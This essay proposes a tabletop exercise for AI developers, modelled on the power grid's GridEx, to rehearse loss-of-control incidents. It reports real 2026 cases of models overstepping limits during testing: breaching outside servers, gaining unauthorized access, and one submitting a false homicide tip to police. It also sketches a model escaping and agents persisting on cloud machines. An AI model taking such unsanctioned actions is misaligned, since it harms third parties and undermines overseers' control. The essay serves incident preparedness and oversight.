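On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, described being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI says the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

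Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but that may not matter much for an exercise. Either way, any AI company employee who had followed the story would want written permission before telling a competitor's planner how long it takes to revoke a model's internet access. If every answer needed a lawyer's approval, planning would take far longer than the six months PJM allowed.

The remedy is mostly administrative: each developer could name its planners, list the subjects they may discuss, and appoint someone who can settle doubtful cases within a day. The Traffic Light Protocol that E-ISAC uses would work for documents. Export control law could be harder to deal with, because AI companies employ people from many countries, and sharing some technical details with a foreign colleague may legally count as an export. That is a good reason to ask for the government guidance early.

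Permission to speak would also have to continue after the exercise. A planner who thinks the final report leaves out a serious failure should know whom to tell and whether they may tell the outside evaluator.

### The joint statement on cryptography

In December 2026, two developers and the government showed how much they could do without a convening body. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Both companies restricted access to the findings and moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems to the first half of 2027.

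The rivals agreed on wording, a deadline and what to keep secret, even though they had no host, membership agreement or antitrust waiver.

The warnings in the days before the statement went less well, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) called them a "chaotic rollout". On Monday, November 30, Anthropic said its models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday the National Security Agency urged everyone to move to the newer standards immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the agency joined CISA and the White House cyber office in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

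The two discoveries were unrelated, and independent cryptographers said that the attack on the newer standards wasn't practical. But a reader could easily have concluded that the government was telling people to hurry to adopt standards that Anthropic had just broken. By Saturday, when Anthropic and OpenAI explained the difference, even security experts had struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and the price of Bitcoin had plunged.

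Tabletop exercises are good at finding this kind of problem. A facilitator who asked each organization to draft its announcement, then read the drafts aloud in order of release, would probably have caught the contradiction in an hour. The companies and officials might have caught it themselves if they had practised together.

The cryptography case was also easier than many AI emergencies would be. The flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics, so neither company had to admit a mistake. Replacement standards were already available. The companies also had time, since they made the discoveries over "recent months" and judged that the public was in no immediate danger.

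In a loss-of-control incident, a developer might have to admit within hours that its own model had escaped, while its rivals decided whether to help, keep quiet or promote their own products. It would need to know whom to call at each rival. After the Hamilton exercises and GridEx III, the participants built something to use the next time. Anthropic and OpenAI say they won't publish the exact timeline of their discoveries. That is sensible while the weaknesses remain dangerous, but it leaves other developers with little to learn from. A host like the Forum could collect a confidential account from both companies now, while the people involved still remember who called whom.

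## Designing the AI exercise: scenario, players and measures of success

AI developers could copy most of GridEx's format. Two days of operational play followed by a one-day executive tabletop would suit them, because their engineers and chief executives also face different decisions in an emergency. But GridEx is designed for an outside attacker, hundreds of participants, and reliability coordinators who can give orders across a region. An AI exercise would have to work with about eight companies, any of which might have caused the emergency, and without coordinators who have that authority.

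The exercise proposed below is the author's own, and no developer or agency has adopted it. The contractor and developer in it are invented, but one of its main events is taken from a real incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026.

### Which of GridEx's choices carry over

| GridEx's choice | In the proposed AI exercise |
|---|---|
| Operational play, then an executive tabletop | Keep |
| A core scenario that each participant adapts | Keep, but with some injects identical for everyone |
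| Planners who know the script and players who don't | Keep |
| An inject freeze weeks before play | Keep, but shorten it |
| No interference with live equipment | Keep, but also practise stopping a real test model |
| An attacker from outside | Replace with a fault in the participant's own model |
| A voluntary survey of planners | Replace with an outside observer at every company |
| Individual results hidden in industry totals | Replace with publication rules agreed in advance |
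| Reliability coordinators with authority over participants | No equivalent, so try out a substitute |
| An exercise every two years | Replace with one every year and short drills in between |

Like utilities, developers need to adapt the scenario because their systems differ. Some run models in their own data centers, and others rent most of their computing. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies other people have downloaded, so its planner would have to rewrite an inject about shutting that model down. The host should still keep a few injects identical so that the eight exercises can be compared.

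PJM stopped accepting changes seven weeks before GridEx VIII. The AI exercise can have a shorter freeze because it has fewer scripts to reconcile. Eight planners could probably find the contradictions between their scripts in one long meeting, so two weeks should be enough.

Developers can also practise stopping a model more realistically than utilities can practise restoring power, because a utility can't black out a town for a drill. A developer can start a test copy of a model on isolated machines, tell the night shift to stop it, and time them.

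### When the emergency starts with the player's own model

A utility that loses a transformer to gunfire is a victim, and its customers will mostly blame the gunman, but a developer whose model breaks into somebody's server has to explain its own product. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had done this during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

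Government testers can cause incidents too. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test 43 times on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. Agencies that test models should therefore take part as players, as well as sending officials to the tabletop.

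The host can choose the fault and give every developer the same one in an invented model, so that nobody has to say whether their company's real models share it. If planners instead asked each developer how its own model might get out of control, an honest answer could end up in a lawsuit, and a cautious one would make the exercise easy. Engineers may object that their safeguards would have prevented the scenario. Planners can handle this by settling the technical facts in advance, as they do for the GridEx tabletop.

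The drawback is that the exercise would not measure how likely such a fault is, but developers and outside evaluators have other tests for that. The purpose of an exercise is to find out what people do once something has gone wrong, so participants have to feel free to make mistakes. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged governments and developers to foster "robust safety cultures". A company could start by promising in writing that mistakes in the exercise won't affect anyone's job or bonus.

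The host also has to decide how bad the fault should be. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible, and recommends investing in resilience beforehand for the latter. An impossible case would give an incident team little to practise, so the exercise should use a fault that players can contain if they act quickly and get help.

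Developers may also depend on the suspect model to investigate the incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for more cases like those of July. It then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which were too many for people to read. If the reviewing model might have the same fault, the company needs another way to check, such as an older model or a small sample that people read themselves. Planners should take the suspect model away from the investigators for at least one morning to see how they manage.

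### Why eight results are hard to hide

About a third of the organizations registered for GridEx in 2023 answered its after-action survey. At the same rate, fewer than three of eight developers would respond, and they would probably be the ones most satisfied with their own performance.

Eight is only a plausible number. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and SpaceXAI would make seven. The eighth could be another company that has published a policy on severe AI risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies.

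GridEx protects participants by reporting only totals, but that wouldn't work with eight AI developers. If the host announced that seven of them had warned the government on time, a reporter could phone all eight. Seven would say they had been on time, and the reporter could infer that the one declining to comment had been late. GridEx VIII had 370 organizations, too many for anyone to try this.

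With so few developers, progress is also hard to measure. If five developers pass a test one year and six pass it the next, the improvement comes from one company, which may just have had better staff on shift that night. The host would learn more by timing the same companies on the same few tasks each year. Eight companies doing ten timed tasks would produce 80 results, though a company that is slow at one task will probably be slow at others.

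The author would settle what will be published before anyone signs up. Every developer would agree to answer all the questions after the exercise and let an outside observer sit with its players. The host would name the companies that took part and those that later made the fixes they had promised. It would publish only the group's median response times and give each company its own figures in private. Because a median could hide a company that did terribly, the observer should also be free to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about any failure that could endanger the public.

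An outside observer can help a company find problems even before arriving, though the company may consider the observer intrusive. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

### Who could do a reliability coordinator's job

AI developers have no equivalent of the reliability coordinator, which can tell two utilities what to do when they disagree in an emergency.

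Cloud providers could do part of the job. They know how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access to it, even if the customer's own staff have lost access to the model. But a provider can see only its own customers, and it usually doesn't know what their models are doing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build models that compete with those of developers that rent their machines.

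A dispute in June 2026 showed why that matters. Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 9, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Three days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, PBS reported. The White House gave Anthropic a 90-minute ultimatum. Anthropic learned at 5:21 p.m. that the government was imposing export controls on it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

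The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described customers' frustration at losing the models without warning. Some had been using them to defend against hackers.

Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the research, said it described a defensive technique, not a jailbreak, though Jassy may still have been right to raise the alarm. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, called the government's approach "ad hoc", according to Digital Health Insights. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, for *They screwed us* (2026), that it was as if the two sides "speak in different languages". The government can get a model taken down within hours, but it may do so before experts have agreed on what the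 problem is.

The author would set up a coordination desk for the exercise, with staff from the host, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a cloud provider that doesn't serve the developer in trouble. The desk would keep a shared log of what each company had reported but couldn't give orders. If players kept asking it for decisions it had no power to make, that would be good evidence that someone needs that power.

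### Two days of play

In the scenario, a contractor called Quillfield Testing has built the same cybersecurity test for all eight developers. An error has connected the test to the internet, and the developers' models have been acting on real websites. Real developers could share a weakness this way, since one partner built the tests behind all four incidents that Anthropic described in September. The account below follows a fictional developer, Pellworth AI.

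Amazon, Google and Microsoft would each enter two teams, one playing the developer and the other the cloud provider. The teams could talk to each other only through the channels any other customer would use.

| When | What happens | Decision it forces | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before | Each planner puts a harmless record of an invented incident in the company's test logs | Whether to report it to a manager | Days until someone finds it |
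| Day 1, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | A reviewer finds that a model sent the police a false tip during a Quillfield test 72 days ago | Whom to notify, and when to warn rivals | Hours until the company calls the police, the government and the other developers |
| Day 2, 2 a.m. | A cloud provider reports that agents using the model are still running on a customer's machines | Who may suspend the model | Minutes until the provider reaches someone with that authority |
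| Day 2, morning | More agents turn up at a second provider, and a hospital warns that it depends on the model | How much to suspend | Time until every agent has stopped, and how many customers lost service unnecessarily |
| Day 2, afternoon | The story jumps ahead a week, and customers want the model back | Who decides that it is safe to restart | Whether the company had written conditions for restarting |
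| Day 3 | Executive tabletop | Who can ask all eight developers to act together | How many recommendations have an owner by the end of the day |

The exercise has to begin weeks early because AI incidents can go unnoticed. A utility knows within seconds that it has lost a substation, but Anthropic didn't notice its January incident until August. A two-day event can't measure a delay like that, so the planner should plant a record of a simulated incident beforehand and measure how long the company takes to find it. The record should include the planner's phone number so that whoever finds it can check that it is part of the exercise before telling anyone outside the company.

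### The false police tip

The first day's inject follows a real case. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page came from a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

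The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had discovered the tip on September 28 and notified the police on October 7. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives the October 7 date. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

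That delay had two parts, which observers should time separately:

- time to detect, from the model's action until someone at the company recognizes it: 72 days
- time to notify, from then until the company tells the people affected: 9 days

A company can shorten the first period by monitoring its models better and the second by deciding faster. If observers recorded only the 81-day total, the company wouldn't know which period to work on.

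The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on an outside server or reached data that should have required permission or payment. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving American government websites and notified each agency. It said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

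In the exercise, a reviewer at Pellworth finds a similar tip, and the company has to decide whether to call the police that day or finish investigating first. Anthropic said it shared its finding as soon as its technical review was complete. One argument for waiting is that a company that calls too early may get the details wrong or blame a model for something a person did.

The author would still call the same day. Pellworth can't tell from its logs whether a detective has been acting on the tip. The company could tell the police that a particular submission is probably false and promise the details later. If the company turns out to be wrong, it will have to apologize to the police, but that is much less serious than misleading a murder investigation for another week.

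Pellworth also has to work out whom else it must tell. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that "loss of control" appears in California's law, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A false tip that harmed nobody probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in California, so the company would have to decide for itself whom to tell. Google faced a similar choice after its Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May. Bot Mutiny reported that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, though Google says the model stopped each time.

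### When to warn rivals

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had gained unauthorized access to the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, where it found similar breaches, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Developers can evidently learn from each other's accidents, and private warnings would let them do so sooner than news reports.

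The exercise can measure how much a warning helps. Exercise control would send the first alert to two developers at 9 a.m., two more at 11 a.m., two at 1 p.m. and the last two at 3 p.m. A developer that hears about Quillfield before its scheduled alert could ask its planner to search the contractor's tests, and the planner would then hand over the alert immediately.

If nobody warns anybody, the last six developers discover the problem two, four or six hours after the first pair. Together they lose:

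(2 × 2) + (2 × 4) + (2 × 6) = 24 company-hours

Now suppose Pellworth gets its alert at 9 a.m. and warns everyone at 10 a.m., and the last six companies find their own cases by 10:30. They lose 6 × 1.5 = 9 company-hours, so the warning has saved 15.

Pellworth could send a useful warning before it knows whether the fault was Quillfield's or its own, though its lawyers might want to wait. The warning could consist of the contractor's name, the dates of the tests and a request to check for internet access, leaving out what Pellworth's model did. Observers should also ask the recipients whether they could act on the warning, because a company could otherwise record a fast time by sending something vague.

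### Who may suspend a model

GridEx players usually go home in the afternoon, but the AI exercise should include a night-time call, because agents work all night and the person on call may be quite junior. In the scenario, a cloud provider phones at 2 a.m. to say that Pellworth's agents are running on a customer's machines, hours after Pellworth thought it had stopped them all. Only the provider can cut them off quickly, and it asks to talk to someone who can speak for Pellworth.

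Automatic controls can help in the first few seconds of an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system, built after the summer's incidents, that blocks certain actions during tests, ends the task and alerts a human. The exercise should test what that human can do next.

The author would let the engineer on call stop any test or internal agent without asking permission. If the engineer made a mistake, researchers would lose a night's work. A named executive should decide whether to suspend a public model, because hospitals and security teams may be using it. But if the engineer can't reach that executive or a deputy within 30 minutes, the engineer's decision should stand. Some chief executives will dislike that rule, and the exercise would show them how often it applied.

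Companies could also make some of these decisions in advance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers prepare for emergencies by announcing how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which thresholds matter and what they will do when a model crosses one. Before the exercise, each developer could give its observer a sealed list of the events that would make it suspend a model. Afterwards, the two could compare the list with what the players did and might find that some thresholds were too vague to recognize under pressure.

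By morning the agents have turned up at a second provider, and Pellworth has to choose between suspending the model for everyone and cutting off only the affected customers. Halfway through, exercise control delivers an order like the one in June, covering only foreign nationals. If Pellworth cannot quickly tell which users are foreign nationals, it will have to shut out everyone, including the hospital. The exercise lets developers discover such a problem before a real order arrives.

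The last move is about turning the model back on. In October, Anthropic said its evaluations would stay off the live internet until it had confirmed that its new monitoring would reliably catch similar behavior. Pellworth's players have to write a similar condition for their own model, make it specific enough to test, and choose someone who isn't responsible for the product's sales to judge whether it has been met.

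### The executive tabletop

The tabletop would bring together the eight chief executives, senior people from the cloud providers, and officials from the White House, the Commerce Department, CISA and California. With deputies, the group would be about the size of the 2013 GridEx tabletop, and small enough for everyone to speak.

The host could borrow from exercises that other organizations have built. RAND, a research organization, runs a series called Day After AGI, in which players simulate a meeting of the president's top national security officials about a crisis in frontier AI. *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at an AI company. That ambiguity is worth copying because officials would probably have to decide whether to step in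 before the developer knew what had happened, as they did in June.

The discussion should start with what the observers saw. If a cloud provider needed 50 minutes to reach anyone with authority at Pellworth, Pellworth's chief executive can explain why, provided the company has agreed to let the others hear about it. The facilitator would then raise the hardest problem with the whole group, which is that the same fault may be in all eight companies' models. Every official who offers to ask for a joint suspension would have to name the law or agreement that would allow it. The cloud providers would say what they would do if one developer refused.

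### How often to hold it

Two years between exercises would be too long for AI developers. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. By October 2, Anthropic (2026) had published a report on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A developer that had held an exercise alongside GridEx VIII in November 2025 would have replaced the models its staff practised with long before GridEx IX.

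There is a reasonable case for holding the exercise less often. It mostly tests people, authority and phone numbers, which change less often than models do. Planning takes months, and companies need time to fix the problems they found, or the next exercise will expose the same ones. Cyber Mutual Assistance, one of the electricity industry's quicker reforms, took about a year to set up.

Many utilities hold smaller drills between one GridEx and the next. The author proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers, with a full exercise every year and a short drill every three months. Each drill would be unannounced, last an hour or two and test one task, such as the 2 a.m. phone call. Executives could also use a drill to try out a decision they had made at the tabletop, without waiting for the next full exercise.

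The drills needn't create much extra paperwork. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months, and a developer could include its drill times in a similar report. If a year proved too short for planning, the host should drop a move from the exercise before lengthening the interval, because a smaller exercise on current models would be more useful than an elaborate one on models that nobody runs anymore.

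### A follow-through rule

Because outsiders can't tell what became of many GridEx recommendations, the author would ask every participant, including the agencies, to accept this rule before joining:

1. Each recommendation has one owner, which has agreed to carry it out with its own staff and money.
2. The owner completes a first step within 90 days.
3. An outside evaluator, using a test chosen in advance, decides whether the owner has finished.
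4. The host publishes the owner and status of every recommendation after six months and again after a year.
5. Anything still open after a year returns as an unchanged inject in the next exercise.

For example, Pellworth might agree to ensure that a cloud provider can reach someone with authority to suspend a model within 15 minutes, at any hour. Its first step would be to write a rota of staff on call at night. The evaluator would close the recommendation after two unannounced calls each reached such a person within 15 minutes.

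Owners would be tempted to accept only easy recommendations. If they completed eight of a report's ten recommendations within a year, the 80 percent completion rate would look good even if the other two were the most important. The evaluator should therefore identify the most important recommendations before anyone volunteers to own them, and report separately how many of those are completed.

If a problem needs a new law or a decision by an agency that hasn't agreed to act, its owner would be responsible only for what the owner controls, such as sending Congress a draft by a certain date. An agency that took part but rejected a recommendation would have to say so in writing within 90 days, with reasons. A clear refusal is more useful than a promise to study the matter, because the other participants would know to plan without the agency's help.

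Publishing the owners' names wouldn't expose much. The host could describe sensitive recommendations in general terms, and a company could avoid the embarrassment of an overdue one by finishing the work. After the October disclosures, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called for "independent, credible, third-party verification" of AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny. The evaluator would similarly check whether the companies had kept their promises.

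With no power to fine developers for missing deadlines, a host like the Frontier Model Forum could instead make every participant agree not to cite the exercise in its advertising or testimony to Congress while any of its important recommendations were overdue.
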